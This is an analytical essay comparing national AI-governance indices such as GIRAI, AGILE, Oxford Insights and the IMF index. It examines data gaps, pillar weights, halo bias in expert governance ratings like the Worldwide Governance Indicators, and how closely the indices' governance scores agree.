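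The effect is small for most countries in GIRAI. According to coverage figures from Adeleke and colleagues, 73 of 2,025 values are missing, all among the enabling conditions. But the gaps are concentrated in some countries. Palestine lacks 8 of the 15 indicators, Kosovo 7, and Hong Kong and Antigua and Barbuda 5 each. When the audit compared the rankings with and without the filled-in values, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved ten or more places, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine each moved four or more. The audit's doubt about whether Antigua and Barbuda's rank reflects its policies applies to Palestine too.

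According to *Data Critique*, 11 countries, including the United States and Canada, had no usable peer average for some indicators under Oxford's 2024 rule, so Oxford Insights left those values blank. It also dropped seven countries with data on fewer than half the indicators, among them North Korea, Monaco and Tuvalu.

It is unclear whether the 2025 edition keeps the rule, because the report by Iida and colleagues has no methodology annex. All seven of the dropped countries are in the 2025 ranking, so Oxford Insights either found much more data on them or now estimates more.

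AGILE fills gaps without using income groups. Zeng and colleagues update last year's figure by the average growth across countries or, if they can't, use the country's own score on related indicators, as in the third row of the invented example. The IMF does not state an income-group rule either. It withholds a dimension score and the overall score if less than a quarter of the variables are available, which removed nine economies, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Taiwan.

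### Definitions of governance that include an AI industry

The AGILE Index starts from the reasonable principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, since a country with powerful AI companies needs stronger rules than one with hardly any. But the overall score is a plain average of four pillars, one of which is AI development, so more development always raises the score, whether or not governance matches it.

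Suppose two countries both score 60 on the three governance pillars, but one scores 90 on AI development and the other scores 30. Their totals are 67.5 and 52.5. By AGILE's own principle that governance should match development, the first country's governance has fallen behind its industry and the second's is well ahead, yet the first country scores 15 points higher overall. To measure that match, an index would have to compare the pillars with one another, for instance by subtracting the development score from the governance score.

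Within the development pillar, Zeng and colleagues score publications, researchers, patents, data centres and supercomputers twice, as a national total and per head, and average the two. The totals favour large economies and the per-head figures favour rich ones. For private investment and newly funded companies, they use the total and its ratio to GDP, and the ratio offsets some of the advantage of size. Research activity, infrastructure and industry also have more weight, at about 8 per cent each, than AI legislation as a whole or the existence of a governing body for AI, at 3.6 per cent each.

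Oxford's 2025 edition has two pillars of the same kind. AI infrastructure covers computing capacity and data, and development and diffusion covers the AI sector and its skilled workers. These two seem to be weighted more heavily than the other four. In the scores that Iida and colleagues publish, Estonia beats the United Arab Emirates on those four and has a higher unweighted average, 75 against 70. Yet the Emirates rank 19th, Austria 20th with an average of 72, and Estonia 21st. If the total is a weighted average of the pillars, the Emirates and Austria can both rank ahead of Estonia only if the first two pillars together carry more than a third of the total, their share under equal weights.

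### Policies that outsiders can find

A policy counts only if the people scoring it can find it. In GIRAI, researchers must support every coding decision with public, verifiable evidence, and a policy topic without evidence gets 0. A government that writes good rules but doesn't publish them therefore gets the same score as one that has none. For enabling conditions, GIRAI estimates missing values rather than scoring them 0.

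Adeleke and colleagues reduce the language problem by using researchers in each country, who read the original documents and save archived copies. The questionnaires, guidance and reviewers' comments are in English. A Kyrgyz researcher is unlikely to miss a law written in Kyrgyz, so the remaining bias probably comes mostly from differences in publication and record-keeping, which require money and staff. Rich governments can be secretive too, and low disclosure may be one reason several Gulf states rank so low in GIRAI.

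AGILE relies on desk research in public sources for nearly all of its governance instruments pillar. It also counts research on AI governance by searching paper titles for terms such as "transparency" and "privacy". Unless the search terms include translations, the search will miss papers titled in Spanish or Chinese. Research activity makes up 5 per cent of the total score.

Visibility can also lower a country's score. GIRAI takes 4 per cent off the score for one documented case of government AI use that poses an unacceptable risk to rights, and up to 10 per cent for four or more. A country on 60 points would fall to 57.6 with one case and 54 with four. The penalty affects 35 countries. Adeleke and colleagues concede that evidence may be scarce where civil society is weak or the state restricts information, so a secretive state can avoid the penalty. In AGILE, the number of recorded AI incidents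 makes up 12.5 per cent of the total score, and more incidents lower it. A country with a busy press will probably appear in the incident databases more often than one without.

### Points that cost little

Passing a law costs little, and the indices award many points for it. For example, a binding AI law might go through public consultation, apply to both government and companies, and fully cover all four of GIRAI's policy topics under trust and safety. Under the published scoring rules, it would earn 15 of the 22 points on each topic, or 68 out of 100, before the government had named a body to apply it. That would add about 8 points to the country's total. Moving from the worst Rule of Law score in the sample to the best would add at most 3.

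AGILE's scoring rules are simpler still. A country scores 100 for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for a published draft, and a regional law that it applies counts as its own. AGILE scores governing bodies, impact assessments, ethical principles and technical standards as yes-or-no questions.

In Oxford's pillar scores, a poor country can overtake a rich one on policy capacity while remaining far behind on AI infrastructure. Policy capacity covers a government's AI policies, the resources committed to them and its international cooperation. Iida and colleagues give 100 on this pillar to Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom, 80.5 to Nigeria and 39 to Switzerland. On AI infrastructure, Switzerland scores 69 and Nigeria 39.

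Even with indicators that cost little to meet, there is still a gap between rich and poor countries. Adams and colleagues report an average GIRAI score of 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, their terms for the UN's developed and developing economies. Since the first edition, the average number of GIRAI topics covered by national frameworks has risen by 83 per cent in the South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and by 35 per cent in the North, from 8.2 to 11.1. Although the South's percentage increase was larger, the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4, and countries earn points for the number of topics covered.

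Money explains some of the difference in scores. Where a framework exists, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases overall and 45 per cent in the Global South, and a country without such evidence gets no points for government programmes. In a foreword to the GIRAI report, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme attributes low implementation scores to weak bargaining power and shortages of infrastructure, finance and technical expertise. If he is right, the low scores reflect a real lack of capacity.

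Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, puts more weight on bargaining power in his foreword. He argues that poorer countries find it hard to impose binding rules because they depend on foreign technology they cannot replace, not because they lack legal skill. He also notes that Peru has passed one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South.

The EU complicates any explanation based on national wealth, because its AI Act supplies roughly two thirds of the enforceable protections added since the first edition. However, enforceability hardly affects the score. Non-binding instruments make up 78 per cent of framework cases in the South and 42 per cent in the North, but a binding document scores only one point out of 22 higher than a non-binding one of the same type. If a lack of regulatory capacity shows up as reliance on non-binding instruments, GIRAI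 scores barely reflect it.

### An index with an open weight on income

The French development agency (AFD) openly includes income in its index. *AIIPI 2026* (Taieb, Zanuso and colleagues, 2026) scores 193 countries on their potential to attract AI investment, with weights based on a statistical analysis of what explains actual investment. GDP per capita, adjusted for local prices, has a weight of 4.85 per cent. The number of AI research articles has a weight of 30.69 per cent, government effectiveness 11.07 per cent and data protection 6.80 per cent. Having an AI strategy has a weight of 2.26 per cent, less than half that of income.

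Income belongs in the formula for an index of investment potential, since investors care about what customers can spend. Its weight is published, so readers can recalculate the scores without it, but that would not remove income's influence. Government effectiveness, connectivity, telecommunications, human capital and two measures of economic complexity also tend to rise with income, and Taieb and colleagues give them a combined weight of about 32 per cent. In the IMF index, AGILE and GIRAI, too, deleting the one or two indicators that most resemble income would change little, because many others are also linked to it.

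The table sets out the routes for each index. "Not established" marks points on which Oxford Insights' 2025 report is silent.

| Route | IMF, 2023 | GIRAI, 2026 | AGILE, 2025 | Oxford Insights, 2024 | Oxford Insights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators close to income | Internet cost as a share of income; secure servers per head | Device affordability | Human Development Index | Telecoms and mobile connectivity indices | Not established |
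| General institutional ratings | WGI, up to 12.5% | WGI and others, within a 30% pillar | WGI, within a 4% indicator | WGI, in most of the government pillar | Not established |
| Gaps filled from the income group | No such rule stated | Yes | No, from past data or the country's own scores | Yes, with 11 exceptions | Not established |
| AI industry or adoption in the definition | Yes, adoption is the stated subject | No | Yes, 25% | Yes, technology sector is one third | Yes, two of six pillars, apparently over a third |
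| Dependence on visible policy | Little, as it scores no policy documents | Yes, acknowledged | Yes, desk research | Yes, partly desk research | Yes, acknowledged for China |
| Points that need little money | Few | Many, within a 60% pillar | Many, within a 25% pillar | Some, such as having an AI strategy | Some, in policy capacity |

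## Are the experts rating governance or rating wealth?

Experts and business managers who rate a government usually know whether its country is rich, and that knowledge can influence their ratings. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the mark for a specific trait. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, using US Army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be.

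If raters give rich countries this kind of bonus, governance scores will rise with income even when rich and poor states have equal capacity. Scholars have debated for two decades whether this happens, focusing mostly on the WGI, the World Bank ratings that several AI indices use as inputs.

### Does growth improve a government's marks?

The dispute began with *Growth and Governance* (2007), a *Journal of Politics* article by the political scientist Marcus Kurtz and the sociologist Andrew Schrank. They argued that the WGI suffer from biased perceptions, skewed samples and a confusion between good administration and particular economic policies. Executives, for example, tend to like low taxes and light rules, so they might rate a state poorly even if it regulates firmly and well.

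Their test concerned recent growth. It used the Government Effectiveness score, one of the six WGI, in this equation:

score = a + b × income + c × schooling + d × log(population) + e × growth in the previous two years

A civil service changes slowly, so two years of strong growth should have little effect on its rating once other factors are controlled for. But Kurtz and Schrank found that the coefficient on recent growth was positive and statistically significant. Of two countries with the same income, schooling and population, the one whose economy had just grown faster tended to get the higher rating.

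Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the WGI, replied in the same journal with *Growth and Governance* (2006). They first repeated the test for all six ratings and for seven years between 1996 and 2005, a total of 42 regressions. They then used the logarithm of income and measured schooling by secondary school enrolment instead of the average education of adults. This enlarged the sample because enrolment figures exist for more countries.

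| Version of the test | Countries | Regressions | Growth raises the score | Growth lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtz and Schrank's equation | about 100 | 42 | 32 | 0 |
| Log income, school enrolment | about 150 | 42 | 6 | 7 |

*The last two columns count results significant at the 5 per cent level.*

Four of the six positive results in the second row come from 1996, and the seven negative ones are the opposite of what a halo effect would produce. The case for using log income is good, since scores follow it much more closely than income in dollars. But Kaufmann and colleagues made both changes and enlarged the sample at the same time, so their table doesn't show which of the three removed the effect.

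Kurtz and Schrank objected to the enrolment figures, partly because effective government could itself raise enrolment. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that enrolment has a correlation of 0.85 with the original schooling measure, and that if it does reflect effective government, it belongs in the equation as an objective control. The second point seems logically right to me, since holding real effectiveness constant should make a halo easier to see.

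Kaufmann and colleagues' other argument uses the original sample. If effective governments make economies grow faster over decades and tend to stay effective, their countries will usually have grown faster in the past two years too. Recent growth will then correlate with the rating even if every rater is fair. They therefore added average growth over the previous 20 years to the original equation. Long-run growth was associated with better scores in all five years they tested, though only weakly in 1998. Recent growth was significant in only one of those years.

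This result is not decisive. The coefficient on recent growth stayed positive in all five years, at between a quarter and three fifths of its earlier size, and with fewer than 100 countries the estimates are too imprecise to tell a small halo from none. Long-run growth could also create its own halo. To address this, Kaufmann and colleagues used a measure of civil service professionalism that Kurtz and Schrank had praised as free of perception bias. It also rose with 20-year growth, but the check covers only 31 countries.

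Even in Kurtz and Schrank's own equation, recent growth has only a small effect on Government Effectiveness scores. Kaufmann and colleagues calculated that it would account for between 1.6 and 5.6 per cent of the differences between countries' scores. In their replication, a country that had grown five percentage points a year faster than another would score 0.13 to 0.29 higher, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 across countries.

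Newer evidence suggests that economic growth affects what ordinary citizens think of their governments. *Growth experiences and trust in government* combines eleven opinion surveys, with 3.3 million respondents in 166 countries, and compares age groups that have lived through different amounts of growth. People who have experienced more growth trust their governments more and rate government performance higher, and the most recent growth seems to matter most. Growth had no similar effect on trust in other people, so a generally better mood probably doesn't explain the result. The higher ratings may still reflect better government performance, because governments in growing economies have more money for schools and clinics.

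The Center for Global Development's *The Costs of Denial* argues that during fast growth, leaders and development agencies overlook corruption and state failure that citizens meet every day, as they did in the Middle East and North Africa in the 2000s. If so, outside experts would be more likely than citizens to rate governance too highly when the economy is growing fast.

### Business raters and everyone else

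Kurtz and Schrank also argued that the WGI give too much weight to business opinion. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that such a bias should show up as disagreement between business raters and others. They correlated the 2005 assessment of government effectiveness from the World Economic Forum's survey of executives with every other source they had.

| Source compared with the survey of executives | Number of sources | Correlation |
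|---|---|---|
| Commercial risk-rating agencies | 6 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Other surveys of firms | 2 | 0.43 and 0.74 |
| Non-governmental and university raters | 4 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| Development banks | 3 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Surveys of citizens | 2 | 0.52 and 0.70 |

Kaufmann and colleagues see no substantial business bias here, and the low figure for one of the two other firm surveys supports them. But the commercial agencies, which sell mostly to businesses, agree with the executives more closely than the rest do, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.63. Part of that gap must come from coverage, because correlations shrink when countries are more alike. The development banks rate only poorer countries, and the citizen surveys cover Latin America or Africa.

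Kurtz and Schrank responded with African survey data in which businesspeople rated government services higher than other respondents did. Kaufmann and colleagues answered that if businesspeople give higher ratings everywhere, the order of countries stays the same, and the WGI depend on that order. They had also tested for ideological bias by checking whether think tanks favoured governments of a particular political leaning more than firms did, and found that they generally did not.

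None of these comparisons can detect a halo that all raters share. Suppose two raters' marks each equal a country's true capacity, with variance 1, plus the rater's own random error, with variance 0.5. Their marks have a correlation of 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. If both raters also add the same bonus for wealth, with variance 1 and unrelated to capacity, the correlation rises to 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.80. The shared bias makes the raters agree more, so strong agreement between bankers, executives and campaigners could result from either accurate ratings or a common halo.

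### Wealth itself

For the AI indices, it matters more whether raters reward wealth, and the regressions on growth cannot test this because they all hold income constant. If raters give rich countries a bonus, the income term includes both that bonus and the real effect of money on government.

Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues suggested in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that a halo effect might explain part of the correlation between income and perceived governance. Kaufmann and colleagues objected that the paper offered no evidence for this, and argued that the halo effect would have to be implausibly large to account for the correlation.

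That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the whole correlation is an illusion. With a correlation of 0.8 between ratings and income, raters would have to draw 64 per cent of the variation in their marks from wealth alone. But a much smaller halo could still change the answer to the question of whether a score adds anything to GDP. Suppose that true capacity and log income, both with a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.6:

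capacity = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × everything else

Income then accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in capacity. If raters add a bonus of 0.4 × income, the rating becomes

rating = 1.0 × income + 0.8 × everything else

and R² rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.64) = 0.61. Most of the correlation is real in this example, yet the ratings make capacity look far more dependent on income than it is. I know of no test in this dispute that would rule out a halo of that size.

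Growth economists had used ratings such as Government Effectiveness and the risk of expropriation to measure institutions, by which they meant lasting limits on what rulers can do. The main argument in the article by Glaeser and colleagues is that these ratings record outcomes instead. A dictator who happens to respect property gets a good score although nothing prevents him from seizing it tomorrow. Glaeser and colleagues found that constitutional measures of constraint, such as the rules for elections and courts, had little connection with the ratings.

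On this view, a rating can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2008), by two of the WGI's creators, defends the use of outcomes, treating measures of formal rules and measures of how the rules work in practice as complements, each with its own weaknesses. But the outcomes that raters have seen mostly concern things other than AI oversight. The Rule of Law rating, for instance, covers contracts, property rights, the police, the courts and crime. A country could do well on all of these without employing anybody who can examine an AI model.

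### Six ratings or one?

The WGI report six separate scores, and AI indices choose among them. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010), Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack tested whether the six scores measure different things. They used factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among the scores. They found that all six appeared to measure a single broad concept.

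Thorndike found the same pattern in the officers' marks, and a halo would explain it. So would the possibility that good governments are good at most things. Kaufmann and colleagues say that few countries have both high corruption and public services that work well. Shared sources could also contribute, because many organisations supply data for more than one of the six scores, so one organisation's opinion of a country can enter several of them. Langbein and Knack's analysis can't separate these explanations, but under any of them, an AI index that imports Rule of Law or Government Effectiveness gets something close to a general opinion of the state.

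Melissa Thomas argued in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010) that the indicators' creators had never established construct validity. They had defined six concepts and assigned hundreds of survey questions to them, but she said they had not shown that the totals measure those concepts. She thought the burden of proof was theirs.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), in *The worldwide governance indicators project*, had already replied to a draft of Thomas's article, along with ten other criticisms drawn from four papers. They quoted her description of the WGI as an "elaborate untested hypothesis", called construct validity "a somewhat obscure term", and rejected all eleven criticisms as either conceptually wrong or without empirical support. I think Thomas has the stronger argument. Anyone who publishes an indicator should be able to show that it measures what it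 is supposed to measure, and a critic who asks for that evidence doesn't have to supply a better indicator.

The makers' strongest defence of the WGI is that they publish margins of error, which few compilers do. How the margins work also shows what they leave out. The model treats each source as the true quality of governance plus independent random error, and gives more weight to sources with less error:

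weight = precision ÷ (1 + sum of all precisions), where precision = 1 ÷ error variance

Three sources with error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 have precisions of 4, 2 and 1, so their weights are 4/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1 ÷ √8, or 0.35, and the 90 per cent margin is 1.64 times that, about 0.58 either way. If all three sources overrate a rich country by 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.44 but the margin does not widen. Shared error would also make the margins too narrow, because the model estimates precision from how closely the sources agree.

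Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), who produce the WGI, concede in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that nobody can directly separate shared error from shared accuracy, since both produce agreement. Their indirect test compares four commercial rating agencies, which might copy one another, with two surveys of executives, who presumably don't read the agencies' reports before they answer. If copying were common, the agencies should agree with one another more than with the executives. For five of the six WGI they don't, and their agreement has not grown since 2005. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive". It counts against copying but has little bearing on a wealth halo, since executives and agencies may both be impressed by prosperity.

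Kaufmann and Kraay also replaced their weights with equal ones, and the new scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the old in 2023. Fewer than 5 per cent of countries moved outside their margin of error on most of the six ratings, but 17 per cent did on Rule of Law, the score that GIRAI uses.

### What the 2025 revision changed

In 2023 the World Bank commissioned an outside review of the WGI. The reviewers asked for "health warnings" about limitations and possible biases, and the Bank added a usage advisory to the WGI website (World Bank, *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators*, 2024). A new team then took over the project and rebuilt the method. Jiang, Jain and colleagues describe the new version in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025). The Bank released it in December 2025, with every score recalculated back to 1996.

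The team screened its sources more strictly, dropping two that national governments produce and one that did not allow comparison between countries. It also added household surveys from the Arab world, Asia and Europe, leaving 35 sources in total. Household and firm surveys still supply less than a quarter of the roughly 264,000 observations behind the scores since 1996. For Government Effectiveness, commercial agencies supply about 40 per cent, the largest share of any group.

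Each source now keeps the same weight in every year, and the world average can rise or fall. Under the old method the average was zero every year by definition, so a country's score showed only its standing relative to other countries. The team also added a scale from 0 to 100, which runs from an imaginary country with the worst possible mark from every globally representative source to one with the best.

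Two of the changes could tighten the links that critics complained about. An indicator may now count towards two of the six ratings, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanically raises the correlation between those ratings. They also removed 27 political indicators, keeping political indicators only if research had linked them to economic or development outcomes. This rule favours indicators that correlate with prosperity. Measures of freedom of association, for example, were dropped partly because the economic evidence was modest. The removals seem to have had little practical effect, since the versions of the two most affected ratings with and without the deleted indicators have a correlation of 0.99.

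The revision does not correct for a halo effect. Jiang and colleagues accept that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions, and they advise readers to consult audits and administrative records too. Dropping any single source hardly changes the scores, with correlations from 0.96 to 1.00, but this check, like the earlier ones, cannot detect a bias that the sources share. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2026) contains the scripts for the revised calculations, so outsiders can examine them.

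### Strict and lenient raters of democracy

Researchers who measure democracy have gone further in modelling the raters. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg and one of the 35 sources of the WGI, asks thousands of country experts to answer questions on short scales, such as 0 to 4. It aims for at least five experts per question in each country and year. One expert may give a 3 where another would give a 2, and most experts rate only the country they know best.

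Daniel Pemstein, Kyle Marquardt and colleagues set out the solution in *The V-Dem Measurement Model* (2015, with later updates). Their model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level, z, with some error, and gives a higher mark when the perceived level passes that expert's own cut-off:

probability that the expert answers k or lower = Φ(cut-off for k − reliability × z)

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. A strict expert has high cut-offs, and a careless one has low reliability. Suppose two experts with reliability 1 rate a country with z = 0.5, and their cut-offs for answering 2 or lower are 0.1 and 1.0. The lenient expert gives a 3 or a 4 with probability 0.66, and the strict expert does so with probability 0.31. Once the model has estimated the cut-offs, it can treat a 3 from the lenient expert and a 2 from the strict one as consistent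 ratings of the same country.

Estimating the cut-offs requires cases that more than one expert has rated. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate several countries, and many to rate short descriptions of imaginary ones. Without this overlap, a high rating for Norway could mean either that Norway is more democratic or that the expert rating it is lenient.

V-Dem's method corrects for differences between raters, so it can't remove a bias they all share. If every expert sees rich countries as 0.3 better than they are, the answers about a rich country with a true score of z have the same probabilities as unbiased answers about a country at z + 0.3, and the model estimates z + 0.3. The method is still a clear improvement on simple averages, which leave in the leniency of whichever experts happened to reply.

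Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a similar argument about changes in ratings over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they compared expert ratings, which show democracy declining around the world, with things researchers can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections. The counts showed little sign of a global decline over the past decade. Little and Meng suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of constant news about threats to democracy. Democracy might be eroding only in ways that take judgement to see, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify that conclusion either.

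In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Carl Henrik Knutsen, Marquardt and other members of the V-Dem team replied that the countable indicators cover a narrow part of democracy, that choosing and coding them also takes judgement, and that the evidence that experts had become more pessimistic was weak. An incumbent's narrow election loss looks like a healthy sign in a table of election results, even if the incumbent had taken over the courts and the television stations.

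In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, John Carey and colleagues looked for bias among experts in 19 waves of surveys on American democracy. Scholars who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other scholars, and neither were those who spoke out about American democracy on Twitter. This makes it unlikely that a pessimistic group of scholars drives the ratings. However, these comparisons would not reveal pessimism shared by all the scholars, and the data cover only the United States.

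In the debate over democracy, Little and Meng could compare experts' opinions with election results, so the two sides could at least argue about what a mismatch meant. In the debate over the WGI, neither Kaufmann and colleagues nor their critics had a comparable objective measure of good government for 150 countries.

### Which AI indices are exposed?

Halo bias can enter an AI index directly, when the people who score a country let its wealth or reputation affect their judgement. It can also enter through ratings imported from elsewhere, even if the index's compilers are fair.

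The IMF index has no expert panel, but among the indices with public weights it is the most exposed to an inherited wealth halo, because its regulation dimension rests entirely on perceptions. If the halo raised a country's score on that dimension by 10 points out of 100, its total would rise by 2.5 points, a modest change because the total depends heavily on infrastructure and skills. Anyone who used the regulation dimension alone to measure how well countries regulate would overrate that country by the full 10 points.

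If the outside expert ratings used by Oxford Insights and AGILE favour rich countries, this halo effect would affect most of the government pillar in Oxford Insights' 2024 edition but only a small part of AGILE's score. AGILE's own coders mostly answer yes-or-no questions, which leaves less room for them to introduce the same bias. Stanford's expert panel sets weights rather than scoring countries, though its weights could favour activities that rich countries specialise in.

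CAIDP comes nearest to rating countries directly, although its researchers work mainly from official documents. A country's general reputation should have little effect on how they score its endorsement of an international text. But a "partial yes" on one of the other metrics is a matter of opinion, and reputation might influence the score in a borderline case.

GIRAI is exposed to both inherited and direct halo, but direct halo is the greater worry because most of the score comes from the judgements of GIRAI's own researchers. The index includes the WGI Rule of Law score, but a 10-point halo in that score would add at most 0.3 points to a country's total. Other indicators in the same pillar, such as egalitarian democracy, may also rest on expert opinion, but the whole pillar would add only 3 points if every indicator in it were 10 points too high.

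Documents limit those judgements. For the 2026 edition, Adeleke and colleagues count 376 policy frameworks and 828 government initiatives, all backed by public sources, so a researcher who admires Switzerland can't credit it with a law that doesn't exist. Researchers still have to decide whether a strategy covers a topic or only mentions it, and whether a training programme has enough to do with AI to count.

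A national coordinator or regional supervisor then checks each decision for missing evidence, an independent reviewer assesses the evidence and the coding, and a central team compares countries and topics. Any of them can send a questionnaire back. Researchers take difficult cases to a shared forum, where they get one authoritative answer for all countries.

GIRAI's researchers mostly assess their own countries, so differences in how strictly they score would look like differences between governments. The central team corrects for this through discussion and comparison, while V-Dem's model does so by estimating each expert's cut-offs. Discussion can take the documents into account, which a statistical model can't, but it leaves no estimate of how much the researchers differed. GIRAI's statistical audit calculates a range for each country's rank by changing the calculations, so the ranges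 don't include disagreement about the coding.

Reviewers know which country they are reading about, so its wealth could still affect how hard they look for evidence. A reviewer who expects a rich country to have rules on AI procurement may respond to a blank answer by asking for another search, but accept the same blank from a poor country. Each decision would then have a proper source, but the rich country would have more evidence on file. GIRAI keeps an audit trail of comments, revisions and requests for correction, so its staff could check whether reviewers sent back questionnaires from rich countries more often.

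## Do the indices agree about which countries govern AI well?

China came first of 40 countries in the 2025 AGILE Index, 0.2 points ahead of the United States, but 42nd of 135 in the 2026 GIRAI. Two sound measures of how well a country governs AI should not differ by that much. There is no true score to check either ranking against. Psychologists had the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and they found ways to learn from how closely imperfect measures agree.

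### Convergence and discrimination

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed two criteria for judging a measure. Convergent validity requires measures of the same trait to agree even when they use different methods. Discriminant validity requires them to agree less with measures of other traits. A measure can therefore fail because it correlates too closely with measures of something else.

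Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, which covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated more strongly, at 0.29 to 0.48, with three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Thorndike had no evidence that the test measured anything separate from general mental ability.

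Campbell and Fiske treat every score as a mixture of the trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because the same people tick high numbers on both, or because of the halo effect. Agreement between similar methods therefore shows mainly that a measurement is repeatable (reliability), while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity.

A full check needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and the correlations between all the resulting scores. For AI indices, the traits could be governance and digital infrastructure, and the methods could be expert ratings and document coding.

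### Agreement between whole indices

Levy Yeyati reports an average correlation of 0.47 among five indices (Oxford Insights, IMF, Stanford, Tortoise and the OECD's digital index), which falls to 0.33 when he adds AGILE and GIRAI. The correlation varies widely between pairs. It is 0.93 between Oxford and the IMF, 0.88 between Tortoise and Stanford, and 0.05 between Tortoise and the OECD. AGILE's correlation is 0.72 with the IMF and 0.50 with Oxford.

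The average of 0.33 is probably too low, because some of the GIRAI figures don't fit together. Levy Yeyati writes that GIRAI barely correlates with the other indices, and he reports a correlation of −0.44 between GIRAI and Stanford's index. But in his appendix, GIRAI's governance score correlates at 0.79 with Oxford's and 0.78 with the IMF's, and its score for "responsible AI capacities" correlates at 0.82 with Oxford's infrastructure score. An index with these components would almost certainly correlate with Oxford's overall index.

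He calculated the overall figures with a spreadsheet function that pairs scores row by row, so if the two lists were in different orders, the function would pair scores from different countries. According to a note on the appendix tables, he compared only countries that both indices cover, so the appendix is the safer source.

Stanford ranks countries on AI activity and GIRAI ranks them on responsible AI, so low agreement between the whole indices is weak evidence that they disagree about governance. Comparing only the parts of each index that concern governance is a better test.

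### Agreement on governance alone

The table shows Levy Yeyati's correlations between six governance scores from five indices. GIRAI appears twice because its 2024 edition scored policy frameworks separately from government actions, which it used as evidence of implementation.

| | Oxford: governance and ethics | IMF: regulation and ethics | GIRAI: frameworks | GIRAI: actions | AGILE: instruments |
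|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMF: regulation and ethics** | 0.85 | | | | |
| **GIRAI: frameworks** | 0.76 | 0.73 | | | |
| **GIRAI: actions** | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | | |
| **AGILE: instruments** | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.60 | |
| **Tortoise: government strategy** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Oxford, the IMF and GIRAI agree fairly well, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.85. AGILE's instruments and Tortoise's strategy score correlate at 0.73 with each other, but at only 0.15 to 0.43 with Oxford, the IMF and GIRAI's frameworks. GIRAI's actions score correlates moderately with all the others.

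AGILE's pillars also correlate weakly or negatively with one another, though they should rise together if they measured a single trait called AI governance. The correlation is −0.34 between the instruments and governance environment pillars, 0.29 between instruments and governance effectiveness, and −0.23 between environment and effectiveness. Part of the reason is that more recorded AI incidents lower the environment score, and countries with many AI laws and standards often have busy AI sectors too.

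### Is the agreement independent?

The Oxford and IMF indices share some data sources. Half of the IMF's regulation score comes from WGI ratings. Oxford's *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* also used WGI ratings of effectiveness and accountability, plus one of regulatory quality. The other half of the IMF's score comes from a World Economic Forum survey question about whether the law adapts to digital business. Oxford had just replaced that question with the regulatory quality rating.

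Shared data can make two scores agree more closely than their separate data do. Suppose each score is half a shared rating and half a separate component, and the rating and both components vary equally. If all three are uncorrelated, the scores still have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the rating. If every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the scores have a correlation of 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.88. So a correlation like 0.85 can arise when the separate components correlate at only about 0.6. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the agreement between Oxford and the IMF is closer to reliability than to validity.

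GIRAI's agreement with Oxford and the IMF is better evidence, because its researchers code documents instead of collecting opinions. Correlations of 0.73 and 0.76 between such different methods would be respectable in most fields. But according to Adeleke and colleagues, the first edition of GIRAI, which Levy Yeyati used, adjusted its pillar scores with coefficients based on general conditions in each country. If the published frameworks scores include that adjustment, some of this agreement comes from general ratings of the state, as does some of the agreement between Oxford and the IMF.

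### Why AGILE's instruments score differs

Correlations shrink when a sample covers only part of the full range, as Campbell and Fiske warn, and AGILE's 40 countries may differ less from one another than countries worldwide do. If a correlation is r across all countries and a smaller sample has only a fraction u of the full spread in one of the scores, the expected correlation in the sample is

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

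Suppose AGILE's instruments correlated with Oxford's governance score at 0.85 across the whole world, as the IMF's score does. If the 40 countries had half the world's spread, the correlation among them would be 0.63. For it to be 0.15, they would need less than a tenth of the world's spread, which is implausible for a group that includes both high-income and middle-income countries. Chance doesn't explain the low correlation either, because with 40 countries the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.17 to 0.44.

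AGILE's other scores also count against this explanation. The AGILE score that agrees best with Oxford and the IMF measures AI development rather than governance. It covers the same countries and has a correlation of 0.82 with Oxford's infrastructure score and 0.81 with the IMF's. The countries could still vary less in governance than in development, since all 40 already have an AI strategy.

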